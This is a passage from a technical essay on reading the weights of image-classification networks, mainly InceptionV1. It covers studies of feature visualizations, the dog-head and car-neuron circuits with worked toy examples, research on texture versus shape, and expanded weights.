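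Lack of expertise did not explain the gap, since experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. The choice of neurons did not explain it either. Neurons chosen for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how networks behave on natural images. This answer is fair here because a circuit is supposed to explain how the network classifies photographs.

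With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was about 65% if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. This result matters most for weight diagrams because a diagram that shows one synthetic picture per neuron gives its reader about as much help as the synthetic image did. The picture still works as a name for somebody who has studied the neuron, but other readers also need photographs.

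Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the causal claim more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

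| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The 323 online participants did no better with synthetic images than with the alternatives. The two lead researchers, who also took the test, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. Someone who always chose the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Synthetic images should have had a clear advantage in this task if they isolated causes in a way people could use.

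A fixed square cannot always cover exactly the part that matters, and accuracy rose when the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been too hard with any reference images. The low scores are still evidence against the claim that the pictures separate causes from correlations better than photographs do, at least for people who spend a few seconds on each question, but they do not show that the pictures are wrong. Circuits researchers spend longer and use both kinds of image, though showing participants both kinds gave no advantage in the experiment either.

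Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, chose photographs over synthetic images because of these results. To reduce the subjectivity of inspecting neurons by hand, they used another network to score each neuron by how similar its five most activating photographs are. This similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human choices in the early layers of a ResNet50, but less well in later ones. Bozoukov, studying InceptionV1 in 2025, still used feature visualization, along with photographs from a range of activation levels.

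### How the network processes synthetic images

A visualization can excite its target neuron through different earlier neurons than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this in InceptionV1. They visualized last-layer neurons, each of which stands for a known category, and compared the activations that a category's visualization and its photographs produce in every earlier layer. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

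The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful visualization could differ from photographs in colours and edges, but object that the mismatch continues into layers that detect object parts. They conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

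This is a serious problem for reading weights. Suppose the picture of a dog-head neuron contains a snout, and a kernel connects a snout neuron to the dog-head neuron. The picture alone does not establish that this connection matters when the network sees a real dog. Researchers can check by multiplying the weights by the activations that photographs produce, as *Curve detectors* does. The experiment also covered only last-layer neurons. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it, so there may be fewer opportunities for a different route, but the experiment did not measure this.

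Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which images activate a neuron most and least is not enough to predict its response to other images. Without further knowledge of the function, always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives the best guarantee, whatever the images show. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for convex functions. The proof rules out relying on maximal images alone. The Circuits researchers had also warned against this, and they have other evidence, including photographs across the whole range of activation and the weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. People with access to a model can also alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead.

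These findings strengthen the objection by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues that the method only moves the problem from weights to features, because a single synthetic picture is not enough to label a neuron. But further evidence can correct a wrong label, as diverse visualizations and photographs did for 4a:143.

### Labels inferred from the weights

Reading a neuron's weights is circular if the neuron's label was inferred from those same weights. Suppose someone sees large weights from snout, eye and fur neurons and labels the receiving neuron a dog-head detector. If they then report that the network detects dog heads by combining snouts, eyes and fur, they are only restating the evidence they used to choose the label.

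The Circuits researchers do use weights as evidence for labels, so the risk of circularity is real. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that a neuron detects curves. Four use only the neuron's responses: feature visualization, dataset examples, drawn stimuli and rotation. The other three use circuits: how earlier neurons build the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a version with handwritten weights behaves similarly. They add that response-based arguments can take a lot of effort for high-level features, while circuit-based arguments are still easy to apply. Circularity is therefore most likely in the later layers, where independent evidence is hardest to collect.

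Circularity can also enter less obviously. When 3b:379 responded to photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, the researchers multiplied the neuron's incoming weights by the activations, visualized the result, and found faint curves in many of the photographs. The finding may well be correct, but it cannot independently support a reading of those same weights.

For the curve detectors, the problem is small, because their responses to photographs and drawings support the label without reference to the kernels. A feature visualization does depend on the weights, since the gradient passes through them, but researchers can make and label one without looking at the kernels. If they label the neurons at both ends this way first, they can then use the kernel between them to test the labels. For example, if a snout neuron inhibited a supposed dog-head neuron, or excited it from above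 the eyes, that would cast doubt on one of the labels. If a label came partly from the weights, researchers need other evidence, such as a correct prediction of what happens when they edit those weights.

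## Reading the kernels: a head on its neck, windows over wheels

If the neurons at both ends of a kernel have labels that do not depend on the kernel itself, reading it takes only a few more steps. *Visualizing Weights* starts from the output neuron and works backwards:

1. Choose an output neuron and take all the weights that lead into it. With 5×5 kernels and 512 input channels, there are 12,800 of them.
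2. Rank the input channels by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and keep the few largest.
3. Draw each of these kernels as a grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.
4. Put a feature visualization of the input neuron at one end and a feature visualization of the output neuron at the other.
5. Read the sign and position of the large weights.

Kernels that lead into the same neuron can be shown side by side, and the kernels between two families of neurons can be arranged in a table. *Visualizing Weights* does this for the curve detectors, which are the easiest case to read. The kernel from an early curve detector in mixed3a to a curve detector of the same orientation in mixed3b has a curved line of positive weights, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Olah and colleagues read this as a check for a "tangent curve" at each point. A long curve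 consists of short curved pieces, and each piece that the early detector finds along the line adds to the total. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where they match better.

The positions in a kernel show where the input neuron is active, which is not exactly where the part is in the photograph. A neuron in the middle of the network has a receptive field much wider than one cell, so a single wheel can activate a wheel neuron in several neighbouring cells. A kernel therefore shows the rough layout of an object's parts, but not their outlines.

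### A head on the correct side of the neck

The dog-head circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. Olah and colleagues' diagram of it links to 14 neurons: two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b (including 4b:409) and two in mixed4c. Over three layers, one pathway of neurons responds to dogs facing left and a mirrored pathway responds to dogs facing right. At each step, each pathway connects to the other with negative weights, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. Later neurons receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

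A reduced version shows what the mutual inhibition does. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position, let *s* be the strength of the inhibition, and let the uniting neuron add up the two pathways:

$$U=\mathrm{ReLU}(L-sR)+\mathrm{ReLU}(R-sL)$$

| Evidence | *U* without inhibition (*s* = 0) | *U* with *s* = 0.5 | *U* with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only (*L* = 1, *R* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
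| Right only (*L* = 0, *R* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (*L* = 1, *R* = 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly left (*L* = 0.9, *R* = 0.4) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With inhibition at full strength, the uniting neuron computes "left or right, but not both", which is called exclusive or (XOR). At half strength, it computes something closer to an ordinary "or". Olah and colleagues claim only that the real circuit has some "XOR like properties". The real weights also depend on position, so two dogs facing each other in different parts of a photograph don't necessarily cancel out. Two heads rarely occupy the same place, so the bottom row of the table probably matters more in practice. In that row, the right-facing pathway receives some evidence, but inhibition reduces it to zero at both strengths, so the head counts only as left-facing.

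The positions of the weights also show how the head and neck must be arranged. When a dog faces left, its head is to the left of its neck. Mixed4b has "head with neck" neurons for each direction, 4b:443 and 4b:429, and the figure shows the kernels that connect the head neurons 4a:222 and 4a:308 to them. The positive weights form a patch on one side of the grid, so a head excites a head-with-neck neuron only on the side where it belongs for that direction.

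The neurons that unite both directions have a different layout. Olah and colleagues report that the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two kinds of head, which allows the snouts to meet at one point. We can reconstruct the geometry if we assume that each head neuron is most active near the middle of the head. The snout is then to the left of that activity for a left-facing dog and to the right for a right-facing one. A uniting neuron centred on the snout therefore needs positive weights on its right for left-facing heads and on its left for right-facing heads. A neuron that responded to either head anywhere in its window would have two similar kernels instead.

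Training could have produced a much simpler detector. A neuron with positive weights for eyes, fur and snouts at every position would respond to most dogs' heads, facing either way, without separate pathways. It would also respond to a jumble of the same parts. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate scheme. They add in a note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways, which bypass the left-facing and right-facing neurons. This weakens any conclusion about what the later neurons require. A photograph with the parts in the wrong places might fail to activate the mirrored pathways and still excite a head detector through the direct ones. How much each route contributes depends on the sizes of the weights and activations, which the essay does not compare.

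The essay also leaves a detailed analysis of the circuit, including edits to its weights, for later. In the 2020 talk, though, Olah mentions that animals facing right are misclassified when the right-facing head-with-neck neuron is removed. There is less evidence for these neurons' labels than for those of the curve detectors, so the anatomical reading is less certain.

### The car neuron 4c:447

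Neuron 4c:447 detects cars. Its three main inputs in the figure by Olah and colleagues come from mixed4b, and the captions give their labels and signs. The window detector (4b:237) excites the car neuron at the top of the kernel and inhibits it at the bottom. The wheel detector (4b:373) does the reverse. The car body detector (4b:491) excites it, especially at the bottom. The neuron belongs to the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, so the top and bottom rows of its kernels are 64 pixels apart. That is a plausible distance between the windows and wheels of a car that fills much of the picture.

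The negative weights reduce the response to objects with the right parts in the wrong order, and they make the response more precise in position. When the kernel is centred too high, the car's windows fall on its bottom rows, where the weights for windows are negative. The neuron is therefore most active where the windows are above the centre and the wheels are below it.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses this example to criticize the method. Anyone who looks at three kernels ignores all the other connections into the neuron, and mixed4b has 512 channels. The paper asks what justifies choosing these three, and how much of the neuron's original behaviour would remain if they were its only connections. It also objects that explaining a car by wheels, windows and a body moves the question back one layer, to how the network detects a wheel. Reading the wheel neuron's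 kernels the same way would answer that, though it would take more work. The question about the ignored connections is harder to answer, since the figure shows that windows and wheels have large weights in a sensible arrangement, but not that they account for most of what 4c:447 does.

Other researchers object to the emphasis on parts that excite a neuron. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, disputes explanations of a rabbit detector as a sum of leg, ear and eye detectors, and stresses inhibition instead. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that inhibition has received far less attention than excitation, although a neuron cannot separate similar things without it. The figure of the car neuron includes negative weights, but step 4 of the procedure gives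 an input neuron the same picture whether its weights are positive or negative. A reader who looks only at the pictures would therefore mistake an inhibitory input for a part that excites the neuron.

### A car neuron on a 3×3 grid

A smaller version of the car neuron can be worked out by hand. It has two inputs, windows and wheels, and a bias of −3. All the weights are 1, 0 or −1:

```
Kernel from windows    Kernel from wheels
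    1   1   1             -1  -1  -1
    0   0   0              0   0   0
   -1  -1  -1              1   1   1
```

Suppose first that three window cells are active in the top row and two wheel cells in the bottom row, each with an activation of 1. The windows contribute 3, the wheels contribute 2, and with the bias the total is 2. Turning the arrangement upside down gives −3 − 2 − 3 = −8, which the ReLU replaces with 0. Other inputs give less obvious results:

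| Input | From windows | From wheels | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three windows on top, two wheels below | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same parts upside down | −3 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Three windows on top, activation 1, no wheels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three windows on top, activation 2, no wheels | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two wheels below, activation 1, no windows | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Two wheels below, activation 2, no windows | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
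| Windows in all nine cells, two wheels below | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Windows alone produce nothing at an activation of 1, but at an activation of 2 they produce more than a complete car does at an activation of 1. If *w* is the activation of the three windows and *v* that of the two wheels, the neuron is active whenever

$$3w+2v>3$$

If photographs never produce activations above 1 in the input neurons, this condition requires both parts, and we could describe the neuron as "windows above and wheels below". If activations often reach 2, either part is enough and "or" would be the better word. The kernels are the same in both cases. In the earlier example of channels A and B, we saw that the bias can make this difference. Here the bias is fixed, but the answer still depends on how active the input neurons become, which we can learn only from images. We can therefore safely say from the kernels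 that 4c:447, the car neuron, "combines" windows and wheels, but to say that it "requires" both we also need to know the bias and the typical activations.

The weights are equal within each row, so moving a wheel from the left corner to the middle of the bottom row doesn't change the output. These weights don't specify one wheel at each end, though a reader might assume so from knowing what cars look like. The last example in the table, which could be a tall building with a bus in front of it, shows the effect of inhibition. The windows in the bottom row cancel those in the top row, and the wheels alone are not enough to activate the car detector.

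The example also shows why inhibition is hard to study from outputs. A blank image, which contains no evidence, gives a total of −3, and an upside-down car, which contains strong evidence against a car, gives −8, but the output is 0 for both. Hamblin and colleagues trace the difficulty to this asymmetry of the ReLU, and propose studying "maximally tense images", which excite and inhibit a neuron at once. In the toy example, a complete car with one extra window in the bottom row is slightly tense. The excitatory contributions add up to 5, the inhibitory one is −1, and the output falls from 2 to 1. The effect of the extra window is visible because the neuron remains active.

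### One picture for each position

The procedure so far takes one input neuron at a time and shows its weights at all positions. *Visualizing Weights* also describes the opposite view, which takes one position at a time and shows all the input neurons together. At each offset (*dx*, *dy*), the weights into neuron *k* form a list with one number per input channel. Such a list is a direction in the earlier layer, so it can have a feature visualization like any single neuron. In the notation of the convolution formula, the optimizer looks for an image *I* that maximizes

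$$\mathcal{L}_{dx,dy}(I)=\sum_{c} W[dx,dy,c,k]\;a_c(I)$$

where *a_c*(*I*) is the activation of input channel *c*. A neuron with 5×5 kernels gets 25 pictures, laid out in the order of the kernel.

In the toy example, the list at each position in the top row is (1, −1), with windows first and wheels second, so the optimizer would look for an image with windows and without wheels. In the middle row the list is (0, 0), which leaves nothing to optimize, and in the bottom row it is (−1, 1). For the real car neuron, *Visualizing Weights* finds that window features generally appear above wheel features in the grid of pictures. This supports the reading of the three kernels, because the pictures use the weights from every input channel, not just those someone chose as most important. The evidence is only partly independent, since the reading and the pictures both rely on the same weights.

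The view fails when one position has large weights from several unrelated features, because a single picture may mix them or show only one. *Visualizing Weights* warns of this for neurons that respond to several different things, and the uniting neurons in the dog circuit are a likely case. Near the centre of such a neuron's window, left-facing and right-facing heads may both have positive weights, although the earlier neurons for the two directions inhibit each other. A single picture would have to combine heads facing opposite ways. Separate kernels for the two inputs avoid the problem because each input has its own grid.

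Negative weights are also hard to see in this view. A picture of windows from the top row of the toy example would look much the same if the weight from wheels were 0 instead of −1, because a picture without wheels does not show whether wheels would have mattered. The pictures are best for a quick overview, and the kernels are better for checking a weight's sign.

### Whether recognition depends on the arrangement

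The kernels show that the total of 4c:447 depends on where windows and wheels are, but not how much InceptionV1's final answer depends on that total. Many researchers have argued that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture or small patches, in which case a neuron that responds to the arrangement of a car's parts might contribute little to the classification of cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used wheels and car windows to illustrate the view they questioned in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Under this view, which they called the shape hypothesis, a network combines simple features into increasingly complex shapes until it can recognize the object.

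Classifying ImageNet images requires little information about how their parts are arranged. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that score each small patch of an image separately and then average the scores, so moving the patches around doesn't change the result. The correct label was among a BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6% of images with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, which is about the level of AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle would. A 33-pixel patch is about two cells wide on the mixed4 grid, so a BagNet cannot compare windows and wheels that are as far apart as the outer rows of the car neuron's kernels.

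A BagNet's accuracy proves that local patches can be enough, but not that an ordinary network uses them the same way. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16 on images scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm, which roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled images are hard for people to recognize. When they covered several parts of an image that were more than about 30 pixels apart, each part affected VGG-16 almost independently of the others. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so VGG-16 may be an extreme case.

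Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used an algorithm that redraws one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of a second, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among the answers that matched either category, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, which has the architecture of InceptionV1, chose the shape 31.2% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, but 81% after training on images with randomized textures. The preference therefore comes from the training images at least as much as from the architecture.

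For man-made objects, the texture images in this experiment often showed many copies of the object next to each other, such as a crowd of bottles. This matters for the car neuron because a texture image for cars could contain many wheels and windows. A network that classified an image as "car" because of such a texture could have used its wheel and window neurons, regardless of how the parts were arranged across the whole picture.

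Later work has criticized the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape, and that it also carried colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the ratio, because a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all the categories they were trained on, the networks named the shape of these mixed pictures only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Most of the answers matched neither, so the published percentages describe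 a small and possibly unusual part of the networks' behaviour.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate images for shape and for texture. For each image, they take the rank of the correct category in the network's full list of guesses, then average one divided by that rank over each set of images. The texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of both averages. It was 0.49 for an ordinary ResNet-50, whereas the older test gave 0.77. The new figure depends on the choice of categories, which were ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The result shows that the network can use shape when an image offers little else, but no image contains conflicting cues, so we can infer little about which cue the network favors when both are present.

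Removing one kind of information at a time avoids the forced choice. Burgert and colleagues cut images into tiles and shuffled them, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping the main edges. They tested 20 people and several networks on 16 categories. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Tiles shuffled, 3×3 | Tiles shuffled, 6×6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
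| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

(CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and a vision transformer compares patches across the whole image instead of sliding a small window over it.)

Burgert and colleagues conclude that a standard ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. Texture contributes something, since smoothing reduces the network's accuracy by a fifth, but cutting the image into small tiles reduces it far more. The 3×3 shuffle, which is closer to a test of arrangement, lowers accuracy surprisingly little. Most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, which may make the networks look more robust than they are, and the cuts between tiles create edges that were absent from the training images.

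The tile sizes also limit what the shuffles show about kernels like those of 4c:447. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3×3 shuffle moves tiles of about 75 pixels and a 6×6 shuffle moves tiles of about 37. The outer rows of the car neuron's kernels are 64 pixels apart, so a window and the wheel below it can stay together in a large tile. Small tiles would usually separate them and might also cut the wheel in half. The drop from 83% to 28% could therefore come from a network that uses the order of neighbouring parts or from one that needs only intact parts.

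*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating arrangement. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, so that one order shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A network scores only if it recognizes both. Because the patches are identical, a network cannot get both right from their contents alone. With nine categories, guessing would get both right about 1.2% of the time.

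BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the edges where patches meet aren't enough to identify the answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, clearly above chance but far below the best models, which came close to people. Two vision transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 23.61% and 77.78%, so good classification does not by itself require much sensitivity to arrangement. The lower-scoring one had learned from category labels and the other from images paired with text. The pictures are generated paintings, so a network can also score lower because it recognizes paintings poorly. Within ResNet-50, though, two pictures made from the same patches had more similar activations than two pictures of the same category, right up to the last layer.

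Doshi and colleagues also found that training on images with altered textures greatly increases the preference for shape on the older test but hardly improves the anagram score. The older test therefore does not measure sensitivity to the arrangement of parts, which a kernel with windows above wheels would lead us to expect. A network could prefer outlines to surfaces and still ignore how the outlines fit together.

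Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training appear to make limited use of how parts are arranged across a whole image. As of 2026, this claim has held up better than the broader claim that they are simply biased towards texture, which looks too strong. The scrambled images, the large tiles and the anagrams all support the narrower claim, using different methods. These results are compatible with the kernels of 4c:447. An arrangement that spans 64 pixels is local compared with the whole image, and a detector can depend on order even if the network has other evidence for the same category. The network also averages over positions at the end, so several weaker local detectors can add up to a confident answer without any neuron that requires a complete car.

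The kernels imply that 4c:447 should respond less when windows and wheels change places, if the window and wheel neurons are equally active in both arrangements. This prediction is narrower and easier to test. Turning a photograph of a car upside down would be a poor test, since the window and wheel neurons may respond less to inverted parts. The experiments on texture and arrangement compare whole networks, mostly through their final answers, and none measures this neuron's response.

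## Connections that pass through other layers

Because of the bottleneck in mixed4c's 5×5 branch, no single kernel connects the window neuron to the car neuron 4c:447. Most mixed4c neurons are connected to mixed4b indirectly. By Szegedy and colleagues' channel counts, only 128 of mixed4c's 512 neurons receive input from mixed4b directly through one set of weights. Another 320 receive it through a bottleneck, and 64 through a pooling step.

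### Bottlenecks, pooling branches and residual connections

Reading the two sets of weights one after the other would require labeling the 24 channels of the car neuron's bottleneck. This is possible in principle but hard, because the channels have to carry information from 512 neurons, and *Visualizing Weights* notes that such compressed channels often respond to several unrelated things. Szegedy and colleagues similarly considered compressed information harder for the network to model, so they compressed it only where a layer has to combine many signals at once. The layers on either side of the bottleneck are wide and easier to label, which is a good reason to connect them directly.

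The pooling branch's 1×1 convolution stores one weight per pair of channels and no spatial layout, although the output depends on nine positions. The Circuits researchers draw this weight repeated over all nine cells. This correctly shows where an input can matter, but not that max-pooling passes on only the largest value, so nine active cells count no more than one.

Residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacks but many later networks have, let distant layers interact. *Residual expansion* (2026) writes the rule as

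$$x_{t+1}=x_t+N_t(x_t)$$

where *x_t* is the input to block *t* and *N_t* is what the block computes, such as a few convolutions in a ResNet. Applying the rule three times gives

$$x_3=x_0+N_0(x_0)+N_1(x_1)+N_2(x_2)$$

In a network with residual connections, each block receives the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs in the same channels, so one of its kernels can connect features that formed many layers apart. *clip enrichment circuits* investigates units in the last layer of CLIP's convolutional network that combine one kind of content from the convolution with another from the residual connection, so the convolution's kernels would explain only part of what such a unit responds to.

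### Multiplying the weights

Expanded weights are the effective weights between two non-adjacent layers. Researchers obtain them by multiplying the weight arrays between those layers, either ignoring the non-linear steps or replacing them with linear ones.

For a bottleneck, let *U*[*c*, *j*] be the 1×1 weight from input channel *c* to bottleneck channel *j*, and let *V*[*dx*, *dy*, *j*, *k*] be the 5×5 kernel from there to output neuron *k*. The expanded weight adds up the routes through all the bottleneck channels:

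$$E[dx,dy,c,k]=\sum_{j}U[c,j]\;V[dx,dy,j,k]$$

In mixed4c's 5×5 branch, each cell of an expanded kernel is a sum of 24 products. If the earlier convolution also covers several positions, the sum runs over every pair of offsets that add up to the same total offset, and the expanded kernel is larger than either original kernel. For example, a 5×5 convolution followed by a 3×3 one gives a 7×7 kernel.

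A reduced car neuron shows what the multiplication ignores. It has two inputs, windows and wheels, and two bottleneck channels, with all biases at zero. Only the middle column of each 5×5 kernel contains non-zero weights, listed here from top to bottom:

```
1x1 weights        to m1   to m2
from windows         2      -1
from wheels         -1       1

5x5 kernels, middle column
from m1:    1   0   0   0  -1
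from m2:   -1   0   0   0   2
```

The expanded weight from windows is 2×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 3 in the top row and 2×(−1) + (−1)×2 = −4 in the bottom row. From wheels it is −2 at the top and 3 at the bottom. The expanded kernels show windows above wheels, which neither set of weights shows by itself. They don't give the right totals, though, because the real network applies a ReLU to *m1* and *m2*:

| Input (each with activation 1) | Total from expanded weights | Total in the network |
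|---|---|---|
| Window at the top, wheel at the bottom | 6 | 4 |
| Wheel at the top, window at the bottom | −6 | −3 |
| Window and wheel both at the top | 1 | 1 |

A window at the top gives *m1* a total of 2 and *m2* a total of −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, but the expanded weights keep it and multiply it by −1, which adds 1 that the network does not. The same happens with the wheel at the bottom. The expanded weights have the correct signs in all three rows, but not the correct sizes. The effect of an input also depends on what else is present. If the wheel neuron already has an activation of 3 at the top, adding a window there raises the network's total by 1, instead of the 3 given by the expanded weights.

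For residual networks, the expanded weights include the connection that skips the block. If *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the linearized weights of two successive blocks and *I* copies every channel unchanged, then

$$(I+M_2)(I+M_1)=I+M_1+M_2+M_2M_1$$

Each route has its own term, whether it goes past both blocks, through only one, or through both. Later work computes similar products, called virtual weights, between features that are directions instead of neurons.

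### Reading expanded weights off a gradient

Nobody has to multiply the arrays by hand. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's weight, so in a network with only linear steps the gradient between two layers equals the expanded weights:

$$E[dx,dy,c,k]=\frac{\partial \tilde h_k(x,y)}{\partial a_c(x+dx,\;y+dy)}$$

Here *h̃_k* is the output of neuron *k* in the linearized network. The procedure has four steps:

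1. Replace every non-linear operation with a linear one.
2. Run any image through the network. The choice doesn't matter, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.
3. Take the central cell of the output channel and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of the earlier layer.
4. Crop the result to the region that can influence that cell.

ProGamerGov (2020), a developer who added the method to the PyTorch interpretability library Captum, replaced ReLUs with layers that pass their input through unchanged, and max-pooling with average pooling. Average pooling only roughly approximates max-pooling. A neighbourhood with one cell at 9 and eight at 0 has the same average as one with all nine cells at 1, but their maximums are 9 and 1.

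You can use this method without knowing how a library stores its weights, which *Visualizing Weights* describes as convenient for unfamiliar models. It also avoids the flipped-kernel problem, since the gradient has the same layout as the earlier layer's activations. However, ProGamerGov found that cropping a 5×5 block from a 14×14 grid lost a row and a column of weights, because a grid with an even width has no middle cell. All the mixed4 layers have grids of this size, so a shifted crop would misplace a wheel or a dog's head by 16 pixels. Changing the rounding fixed the problem.

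The kernels that *Visualizing Weights* obtains by expanding weights across several layers often have smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. The article shows the weights from conv2d1 to 3b:268 as a typical case and says it is unclear how to interpret such shapes. Some smoothness is expected whatever the neurons detect, because combining several small kernels spreads their weights over neighbouring cells, and average pooling blurs them further.

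### A neuron for the absence of colour

Expanding the weights can also simplify a circuit whose intermediate neurons already have labels. Neuron 3b:208 responds to black and white at the centre of its window. The five mixed3a neurons with the strongest weights to it distinguish black-and-white from colour. These direct weights show that 3b:208 combines several black-and-white detectors, but not how a network detects black and white.

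The weights into the black-and-white detectors answer this. Nearly all the large ones are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. Such a detector is active by default and any colour turns it off, so it roughly computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or colour 3)". In a version with two colour neurons, whose activations are *r* and *s*, a black-and-white detector *m* and the total *T* of the centre neuron might be

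$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-r-s),\qquad T=2m$$

The expanded weight from each colour neuron to the centre neuron is 2×(−1) = −2. *Visualizing Weights* shows the eighteen strongest expanded weights from conv2d2 to 3b:208 and concludes that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre. Several different-looking detectors in the intermediate layer contribute to one simple pattern in the layer before it.

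The path between these two layers includes several convolutions, ReLUs and a max-pooling step, so the approximation is cruder than for a single bottleneck. In the two-colour version, a grey image gives *T* = 2, and one colour with an activation of 1 reduces it to 0. Adding a second colour doesn't change *T*, because *m* is already off, but the linearized total falls to −2. The weights also don't explain why the neuron is ever active, because its activity on a grey image comes from the bias of the black-and-white detector. The main conclusion, that colour at the centre can lower the total but never raise it, still holds despite the approximation.

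### Boundary detectors and the weights that cancel

The same operation fails for neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. The neuron combines several cues, including edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. Another cue comes from high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen high-low frequency detectors. They often respond where a detailed object in focus, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, stands against a blurred background. They also respond to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, where there is no separate background, so they are not boundary detectors themselves. The researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated them. Each detector responded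 to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all orientations. Similar detectors also appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, at about the same relative depth.

Their construction is simple. Most of the strong weights come from two groups of conv2d2 neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. The fine-texture neurons excite a detector on one side of its window and inhibit it on the other, and the smooth-texture neurons do the reverse. (Factoring the weights brings out the same two groups.)

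A boundary can have its fine texture on either side. Neuron 3b:345 accordingly has positive weights, along a vertical line, from detectors for both arrangements. Leaving out the smooth-texture neurons, let *L* and *R* be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. Let *P* and *Q* be the two high-low frequency detectors, and *B* the boundary detector:

$$P=\mathrm{ReLU}(L-R-1),\qquad Q=\mathrm{ReLU}(R-L-1),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(P+Q)$$

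The expanded weight from *L* to *B* is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, and the one from *R* is 0 as well. The network nevertheless responds strongly to both:

| *L* | *R* | *P* | *Q* | *B* | Gradient of *B* for *L* and *R* | Linearized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 and −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

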